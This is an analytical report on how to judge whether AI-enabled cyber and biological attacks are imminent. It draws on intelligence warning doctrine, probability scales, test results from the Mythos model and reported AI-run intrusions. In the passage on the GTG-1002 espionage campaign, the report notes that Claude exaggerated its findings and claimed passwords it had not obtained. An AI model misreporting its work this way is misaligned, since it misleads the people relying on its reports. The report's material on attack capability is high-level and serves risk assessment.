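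Grabo therefore ranked an analyst's judgements from most to least trustworthy: whether the adversary is preparing to attack, whether the preparations are complete, when they will be complete, and the date of the attack. She advised giving a range if anyone insisted on a date. Applied to AI, her ranking implies that a claim that some group is preparing to use a model in an attack would deserve more trust than any claim about the month of the attack. The signs may also be harder to see, because an attacker who rents computing power and runs software agents does not have to move tanks along a road. Defenders could therefore have little or no tactical warning.

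A correct warning can still fail. On 15 November 1950, an interagency committee in Washington warned that major Chinese intervention in Korea was likely. Nobody ordered a halt to the American advance, and the Chinese struck in force eleven days later. Proctor (2024) describes warning as something intelligence services communicate to prompt a response. By that standard, the Korea warning would be a failure even though the forecast was good. Ikani (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) argues for judging warnings on a spectrum from complete failure to full success, which seems fairer to the committee.

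### Grading the source and the report

Many Western services use the Admiralty code, which gives each report two grades. A letter from A (completely reliable) to F (impossible to judge) rates the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (impossible to judge) rates the information. An improbable story from a usually reliable informant would get B5.

The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. For at least a year before the Korean War, American intelligence received about one report a month that the North would attack on a particular date. The report predicting an attack in June 1950 proved correct, but analysts had given it no more weight than the rest. Grabo thought they had no reason to do otherwise, given its uncertain source.

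Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), now requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources in more detail. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive. Analysts may need to describe factors such as a source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that someone is deceiving them.

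The distinction is useful for claims about AI. A company that announces that its own model can break into banks has excellent access to the facts, but its motives are mixed because the announcement may both alarm regulators and advertise the product. An analyst would want a second source, ideally an outside laboratory that has run its own tests, before treating the claim as confirmed. The estimates that Gladstone collected from staff in 2024 also came from people with good access, but nobody could confirm the figures because they were private opinions about the future. The code is meant for reports of fact, so forecasts need to be assessed differently.

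### Words for probability, and confidence in them

In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed tying such words to numbers. American and British officials now do this, with slightly different scales. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British scale.

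| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
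| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The British bands have gaps between them, which discourages arguments over whether a judgement is 79 or 81 percent. "Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead an ordinary reader, because analysts use it for events they think are slightly less likely to happen than not.

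Neither scale includes a time period, so the analyst has to add one. An attack can be "highly likely" in the next week or in the next twenty years. The UK's terrorism threat level in May 2026 was severe, according to ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), but that level doesn't specify a period. The Five Eyes warning about AI gives a period, "months", but no probability.

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a probability is and how easily new information could change it. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst who judges an attack very likely on the word of one informant might have low confidence in that judgement. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

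British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. AI's complexity and volatility will often lower that confidence. A judgement about what models can do may be out of date within months, even if it rests on careful tests.

These rules date partly from a well-known failure, the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes, which stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how analysts express uncertainty. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief called the American scale of probability terms restrictive and cumbersome and thought analysts seldom consult it. So it is risky to read every official "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, and it makes no sense to read a politician's speech that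 way.

### Acute and chronic risks

Governments have to sort threats by the kind of planning they need, as well as by how near they are. The British register focuses on acute risks, which are discrete events that require an emergency response. Chronic risks are longer-term challenges, and the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, listed 26 of them. It describes them as wearing away the economy, communities, the way of life or national security, and notes that they can make acute risks more likely or more damaging.

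For each acute risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario. They discard the highly unlikely variations and describe the worst that remains plausible. This gives hospitals, councils and fire services a specific event to plan for. The Cabinet Office explains that the scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. The percentage in the register is the chance of that scenario, so a milder version of the same event may be much more probable.

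Readers often mistake worst cases for forecasts, as headline writers did with the Gladstone report. Jeremie Harris gave no probability for his blackout scenario, so a planner would have trouble deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

Inclusion in the register is also weak evidence that a threat is near. Another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes an earlier test for including an event in the classified assessment behind the register. The event had to be a credible possibility within two years, and one way to show this was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year.

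The government placed AI among the chronic risks in the 2025 edition. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next one would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. He said that officials kept all the risks under review, but he did not promise to include a loss-of-control scenario.

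The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July with seven new risks. According to Defence Online (2026), these include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and AI is making such attacks more sophisticated and more common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* noted that some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. In these accounts AI makes other emergencies worse, which fits the idea of a chronic risk.

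The chronic label means that officials see AI as a continuing pressure rather than a single event they could plan for. It does not imply that the danger is mild or distant. The label is reasonable for AI's effect on crime or jobs, but it suits loss of control less well. A system that escaped and did serious damage would be an emergency like any other, and the emergency services cannot work out what to prepare from a general entry on AI.

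### Lead time

A probability over a long period can leave the timing of an event completely unclear. If a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent over ten years, how much of that risk falls in the first year depends on the hazard, which is the chance of the event in each year, given that it has not happened yet.

The chance of getting through all ten years without the event is 70 percent. That chance equals e raised to minus the sum of the ten yearly hazards, so the hazards must add up to 0.357. If they are equal, each is 0.0357, which gives a 3.5 percent chance every year. If the hazard doubles each year, the total divides into 1,023 shares, with 1 for the first year, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on up to 512 for the tenth. The chance is then about 0.03 percent in the first year and, if nothing has happened before, about 16 percent in the tenth.

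| | Constant hazard | Hazard doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in year one | 3.5% | 0.03% |
| Chance by the end of year five | 16% | 1.1% |
| Chance in year ten, if nothing has happened before | 3.5% | 16% |
| Chance by the end of year ten | 30% | 30% |

Two forecasters can both say "30 percent in ten years" even though their first-year chances differ by a factor of a hundred, if one assumes a constant hazard and the other assumes a hazard that doubles every year. If defenders catch up and the hazard instead halves every year, the first-year chance is 16 percent, which would make the threat near. The ten-year figure alone is therefore no evidence of imminence. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade would mean about 1 percent in the first year under a constant hazard and about 0.01 percent under a doubling one.

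The second calculation concerns the defence. Suppose two companies have a model that can disable the control systems of water plants, and anyone will be able to get a similar model in six months. Replacing the vulnerable controllers takes 18 months. If the work starts today, the plants will be exposed for a year, from month 6 to month 18, and each month of delay adds another month. Avoiding that exposure entirely would have required starting a year ago, so operators need to decide now, even with no sign of an attack. If they wait for signs, those will come too late to be useful.

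The latest safe date to start a defence is the date the threat arrives minus the time the defence takes. If the model were going to spread in 30 months, the operators could spend a year learning more before committing any money. Gladstone's proposal to keep rivals 18 months away from the best existing models relied on the same subtraction, but would have delayed the threat instead of speeding up the defence.

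This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can produce an urgent deadline by guessing an early arrival date, and the deadline is only as reliable as that guess. It also doesn't show that anyone will attack, so the cost of the defence and the chance that it won't work still matter. A quick partial measure, such as disconnecting the plant's controls from the internet, may cover much of the gap for far less money.

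### A checklist

Analysts can use four questions to sort threats into near, plausible but undated, and speculative. A threat is near only if all four answers fall in the first column. It is speculative if the capability, or the route from capability to harm, is mostly assumed. All other threats are plausible but undated, and many of them are serious. Lead time is a separate question, because a threat with no date may still need a decision today if the defence against it is slow to put in place.

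| Question | Near | Plausible but undated | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be done? | Tests or incidents have shown the whole capability | Tests have shown part of it, and a measured trend points to the rest | The capability is mostly assumption |
| Who or what would do it, and how? | A known actor, or a system already running, can reach the target | The steps are clear, but nobody has identified an actor or system about to take them | Important steps are missing |
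| What are the signs? | Indicators chosen in advance have appeared, and they would be rare otherwise | Analysts have named indicators, but few have appeared | Nobody can name an indicator |
| How likely is it, and by when? | A substantial probability within months, with the confidence stated | A probability over many years, or one with no period | A worst case with no probability |

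## Is an AI-enabled cyber attack imminent?

Cyber attack has the most evidence of the four threat models, because laboratories can test AI models on simulated networks and real attacks leave traces. The most quoted official warning is a joint statement signed on 22 June 2026 by the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries.

### The Five Eyes statement

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a short letter from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies to company boards and executives. The agencies wrote that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", which is a claim of present harm, but they cited no incident. The rest of the letter is about capability. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

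Press accounts were more specific than the letter. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available to the public within the year. They may well have meant that, but in the letter they did not say what would happen within months. Near the end, they also warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years". That is advice about how often to revise a plan, and it would be sound even if no large attack ever came.

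The agencies gave no probability or confidence level, named no attacker and, as CyberScoop pointed out, cited no secret sources, so nobody could later judge whether the forecast was right. But boards did not need a probability to follow the advice, which was to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, control access more tightly and rehearse for a breach. The agencies described these steps as "not new", and most organisations would benefit from them at almost any level of threat.

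### The British forecast of 2025

One of the signatories, Richard Horne, runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). About a year earlier, in May 2025, his agency had published a forecast on the same subject in the fixed vocabulary of British intelligence. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* contains these judgements, among others:

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term used | What the term means |
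|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |
| AI tools for intrusion spread to more states and other groups | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay as they are | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
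| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |

The NCSC gave no confidence levels, but it warned that "technical surprise is likely", so its numbers are best read as rough estimates. It expected AI to improve existing techniques more than create new ones. It also thought advanced attacks were "unlikely" to be possible without skilled people involved, which still left roughly a 30 percent chance that they would be.

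### What models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with tightly restricted access, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 the following month.

Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18 percent of the time by luck. The result is therefore much better evidence that a model can finish such an attack than of how fast models are improving. To estimate the rate of improvement, the Institute looked at the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On METR's version of this measure, which requires a model to succeed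 80 percent of the time, the Institute estimated that task length doubles every 4.2 months, or grows about sevenfold in a year. Recent models also did better on the Institute's own cyber tasks than its earlier trend had predicted.

The simulated network had no defenders, which matters a great deal in a 32-step attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that the steps are equally hard and independent. An AI model that completes 60 percent of its attempts then succeeds at about 98.4 percent of steps. If a defender had a 5 percent chance of stopping it at each step, its completion rate would fall to about 12 percent. But an attacker can easily run many attempts, and twenty at that rate would give a better than 90 percent chance of at least one success. This assumes that defenders learn nothing from earlier attempts, though real defenders would. So the test can't settle how the model would do against a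 well-run bank, and is more informative about a small company where nobody is monitoring the network.

The Next Web (2026) reported that in earlier evaluations Mythos also found thousands of zero-day flaws (flaws with no fix yet) in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Many real flaws are of little use to an attacker, so the count overstates the number of ways to break in.

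### Senator Warner's claim

On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...", as quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

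Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy, which is available on video in PBS's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee's page, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), includes Elizabeth Warren's statement and questions but not Warner's remark. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* quotes a milder version of his claim from April, that Mythos was able to "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems". By June he was describing a break-in as something that had happened. He may have learned of test results in between, or he may just have stated the claim more strongly.

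The claim became more exaggerated as others repeated it. The Economist quoted the sentence, and Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* made it a headline without attribution and placed the remark in a hearing of the wrong committee. Social media users wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reported that there had been no breach and that Warner was describing an exercise in which the government attacked its own systems. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said the quote should not be read literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out the caveats.

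An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The official said that in joint tests by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies, Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

On the Admiralty code, Warner might get a B as a source. His position gives him good access to such briefings, but he was repeating what someone else had told him and using it to argue for compulsory testing of models before release. His sentence makes two claims, which need separate grades for information. The first, that Mythos found weaknesses in secure government systems within hours, deserves a 2, probably true. The official's account supports it, but the official is anonymous and may have relied on the same briefing as Rudd, so the account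 doesn't count as independent confirmation. The second, that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours, deserves a 4, doubtful, because it rests on one second-hand sentence and the official claimed much less.

In a letter opposing US restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 cyber security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". They wanted the restrictions lifted, which gave them a reason to play down the difference between Mythos and other models. But if they are right, defenders are worse off, because keeping Mythos from attackers would achieve less.

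Even the grade-2 version of Warner's claim is evidence on only the first of an analyst's four questions, suggesting that the capability exists, at least in part. The government's own testers used it, with permission. A hostile state would need a comparable model and a way into networks that the government works hard to isolate. Warner mentioned no sign that anyone was preparing such an attack, and he gave no probability or date. Practitioners quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) sensibly advised separating and monitoring old systems now while planning to replace them later.

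### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its AI model Claude. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. It said the group had tried to get into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, while people made the main decisions. China denied involvement.

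Some security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had published few of the technical traces that other companies would need to check its account, and it had an interest in showing both that its model was powerful and that it could catch abusers. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which weakened the case that the attack was autonomous. Security companies enthusiastically repeated Anthropic's account. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, for example, describes the campaign as a complete change in cyberwarfare. Palo Alto Networks sells defences against such attacks and was relying on Anthropic's report, so its paper is not independent evidence.

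Google's reports provide separate evidence, because the company sees attacks on its own customers and investigates breaches for others. In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers who had become more productive with AI in late 2025. By May, the group was describing attackers' use of AI on an "industrial scale". That month Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but early discovery may have prevented this.

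A bigger step followed on 16 November. According to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google had found a system that discovered and exploited software flaws with nobody directing each stage, the first it had seen. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (2026) called the attack Russian, but the evidence was that the system's files contained notes in Russian. The Romanian news article *Google* (2026) points out that this does not prove that the Russian state was involved or even that the operator was in Russia. Google also found data taken from the victims, so this was more than an experiment.

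Governments reported more cases within days. The European Commission took some services offline to contain an AI-assisted attack but had no evidence that data had been stolen (Arghire, *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*, 2026). India's national response team warned of attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). In December, Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker reached subscriber records and compromised three servers in 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

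The Swiss cases come closest to the attacks on infrastructure that most people have in mind. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The attacks caused no major disruption, and nobody knows who was responsible. In the same week, Italy's response team reported that AI-directed agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours, and the NCSC wrote that it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September.

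These reports establish that harm is already occurring, but they are poor evidence of its scale. The NCSC reported a marked rise but gave no figure. All five Swiss victims came forward voluntarily within a few days, and a burst of reports can reflect new attention as well as new attacks. The Swiss agency also said at first that every known attack had succeeded, then changed the count without explaining why. According to the Italian team, each action by an agent can look like normal traffic, so investigators have to infer from the speed and pattern of the actions that an AI was at work. They will miss some AI-run attacks and will probably attribute some ordinary ones to AI.

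Outages are even harder to interpret. Human Events linked a run of American technical failures to AI attacks, based on what "some" people had said. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly digest of AI news, noted that the organisations mostly denied any attack and blamed rushed updates or systems overloaded by AI. He was openly suspicious of the denials, but his suspicion is not evidence of an attack.

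British totals for the year to August 2026 are also a reason for caution. The NCSC received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The year before, it handled 429 incidents and rated nearly half of them nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, which is not certain, serious incidents fell by more than half in the year that Mythos appeared. The count ended in August, just before the NCSC's marked rise began in September, so it doesn't cover the autumn. But it does show that a jump in capability need not produce a jump in serious harm within a few months.

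The NCSC's 2025 forecast has held up well. AI-enabled attacks have become more common, more groups have the tools, and attackers are mostly exploiting old weaknesses faster. Its judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 is the most open to doubt. Google's case was automated, but whether it was "advanced" is debatable, because the flaws that such systems find are relatively simple and the apparent targets were ordinary websites. Even if it was, one such attack would not show that the estimate was bad, because events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often.

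### How fast the capability spreads

Mythos is available only to vetted organisations, so the danger from criminals depends partly on when they can get a model as good. The AI Security Institute has estimated that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. CyberScoop puts the usual gap in general capability at six to eight months.

Mythos Preview first finished the Institute's simulated attack in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months the Institute estimates, an equivalent would have appeared between August and November, but it is not clear that one did. Mowshowitz wrote late in the year that no open model had yet matched the class of Fable, the limited version of Mythos that Anthropic sells to the public. He also wrote that one widely used index showed a very large gap between open and closed models. That index measures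 general ability, and an open model could be further behind overall than it is at hacking. However, the Institute's estimate is an average over past models, and the gap may be wider for the best ones.

Attackers in autumn 2026 could work without the best AI models. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the NCSC found that attackers were combining software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or buying access to other models from illegal resellers. The FBI said that a variety of attackers had been using one such tool since at least August against targets in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors. The Swiss agency reported that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but nobody knows how many of them work well.

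Limiting access to a frontier model therefore gives defenders time. If the lag is six months, the organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos have about six months to fix the vulnerabilities it finds before others can find them too. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can fix them.

### Do defenders gain as much?

AI may favour defenders, because a flaw that a company finds and fixes is closed to every attacker. Companies also have their own source code and can legally test their own systems as often as they like. Anthropic built its restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, on this reasoning, and the NCSC has a project that uses frontier AI to search government code. The project's pilot found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In the long run, using AI to check software before release could leave attackers with far fewer flaws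 to find.

But a fix protects only those who install it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years. Hospitals and factories can't always install an update at once, because they have to test it first and may have to stop a machine to do so. Some old systems will never get one. Meanwhile, attackers learn from the announcement of a fix that anyone who hasn't installed it is vulnerable. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days.

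In an invented example, an organisation takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers take five to start exploiting the flaw, so each flaw leaves it exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises only to 29 days. But if AI also uncovers ten times as many flaws, the total rises to 290 days (counting each flaw separately). The number of flaws matters far more here than the attackers' extra speed. If the organisation installed fixes in three days, its total exposure would be 20 days, slightly less than the original 25, while one that still took 30 days would be exposed for more than ten times as long as before. The NCSC described a similar gap when it called a "digital divide" between well-defended and vulnerable systems almost certain.

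For the next year or two, attackers probably have the advantage over slow organisations. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* describes easier attacks as the near-term effect and better defence as a future prospect. The NCSC hopes AI agents will one day find and contain intrusions at machine speed, according to Futurescot, but the national programme to build automated defences will take five years.

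Patching is also only part of the problem. In the NCSC's recent cases, the weaknesses included passwords left in shared code, missing authentication and badly configured systems, which organisations can correct without waiting for a software company. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Horne blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". The remedies are known and fairly cheap, but many organisations have not used them despite having had them for decades.

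### How near is a serious attack?

The answer depends on the type of attack. AI-enabled break-ins at poorly defended organisations, leading to theft, fraud or a few days of disruption, have already begun, so "imminent" is if anything too weak a word for them. All four of the analysts' answers for these attacks fall in the "near" column: the capability has worked outside the laboratory, attackers are using it, several national agencies have independently seen the signs, and more such attacks are close to certain in the coming months.

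An attack that shuts down power, water or payments for a large population is plausible, but its timing is unknown. Models have completed a long simulated attack on an undefended network, and AI agents have got into the computer systems of two Swiss infrastructure operators. No publicly reported AI-run attack has caused major disruption at such an operator, and attackers who get into a company's computers usually have more work to do before they can control its machinery. Hostile states have the skill and may have the intent, but that was already true before these models existed, and the threat of retaliation restrains them as much as before.

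The closest thing to an official probability is in the NCSC's annual review of November 2026. According to techUK's summary, the agency expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in the UK. If "likely" has its usual official meaning of 55 to 75 percent, and the risk is spread evenly over two years, the chance in the first six months is about 18 to 29 percent. That is substantial, but the forecast would come true if criminals locked one water company's office computers without interrupting the water supply. Horne also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months", but "real prospect" is not on the official scale, and he was speaking of the number of incidents, not their severity.

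Two kinds of evidence would justify judging the larger attack to be near. One would be tests in which models regularly beat human defenders on a realistic copy of a power or water network. The other would be signs that a particular group had used AI tools to get into real networks of this kind and was keeping its access without stealing anything. That would suggest the group was preparing an attack, since one that wanted to steal data would have little reason to wait.

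In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even well-funded state programmes struggled to pass know-how from one team to another. If she is right, acquiring that know-how would remain the harder obstacle even with a chatbot that could supply every published method.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. Thousands of secondary-school and university students learn to handle liquids and keep samples sterile every year, which takes them days or weeks, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the basic skills. The disagreement is about whether that premise is true, which is hard to check in public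 because a convincing demonstration would also serve as instructions.

The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

A second reply is that some participants failed because the AI gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the task in which participants had to join pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which seemed to show that the others had failed at the physical lab work. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in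 their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a success rate of 41 percent.

That figure may overstate how well novices would do, since the people who chose correctly were probably the more able ones. Still, most of those who had everything right on paper failed in the lab, so practical skill does matter. The reanalysis changes the forecast because better models can correct mistakes in the advice, whereas they would do little if lack of practice had caused all the failures.

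## Is an AI-enabled biological or chemical attack imminent?

No publicly known biological or chemical attack has relied on AI, so analysts have no incidents to study, unlike with cyber attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project or released a pathogen by itself. Analysts instead rely on experiments with volunteers, developers' tests of their own models, and the history of people who attempted such attacks without AI.

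### The chain from intent to release

To carry out a biological or chemical attack, someone has to want to cause mass harm, choose an agent (a germ, toxin or chemical), acquire the materials, produce the agent in a usable form, and deliver it to the victims. Failure at any step stops the attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person might do what used to take a team of experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones.

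| Link | Help that AI might give | What remains for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | None needed, since the attacker already has it | Keeping to the plan for months or years |
| Choice of agent | Gathering scattered information, proposing new designs | Judging which ideas would work |
| Acquisition | Planning purchases, perhaps getting past suppliers' checks | Getting materials and a laboratory without attracting attention |
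| Production | Explaining procedures, diagnosing failures | Doing the laboratory work and surviving it |
| Delivery | General planning | Equipment, testing and access to the victims |

In the best-known chemical example, which concerns the choice of agent, researchers reversed the goal of an AI model built for finding drugs, so that it looked for toxicity instead of avoiding it. It listed 40,000 candidate molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). But a lack of designs is not what holds chemical attackers back. Chemists have known of extremely lethal molecules for decades, and an attacker would still have to make one.

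### A trial in a real laboratory

Early studies of uplift, meaning how much AI improves a person's chances of success compared with other tools, asked people to plan an attack on paper. Chan and colleagues cite two, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research institute RAND, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. By early 2025 the models were much better. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), though answering questions is a different skill from doing laboratory work.

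Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received goals but no instructions, and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

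Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

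Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it. They estimated a probability of about 86 percent that AI helps at all.

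### What the null result can show

The trial had only nine successes on its main measure, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead of the one without AI. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to be large enough to detect a difference between success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36 percent of the time.

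So the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't distinguish a model that gives no help from one that gives moderate help. The result was still lower than most people had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. Their median prediction for the AI group was 27 percent, and the virologists among them predicted 40 percent.

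The outcome that matters for security, making a real weapon, is also much rarer than the one measured in the trial. Suppose that one novice in 1,000 could do it without AI and one in 200 could do it with AI. This fivefold uplift would be a serious problem if thousands of people tried, but a trial of this size would produce no successes in either group about 63 percent of the time.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have none of that help and would need to hide. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and recruit a friend with a biology degree, all of which the trial ruled out. One of the people behind the trial writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having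 helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such studies overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

### Is laboratory skill the barrier?

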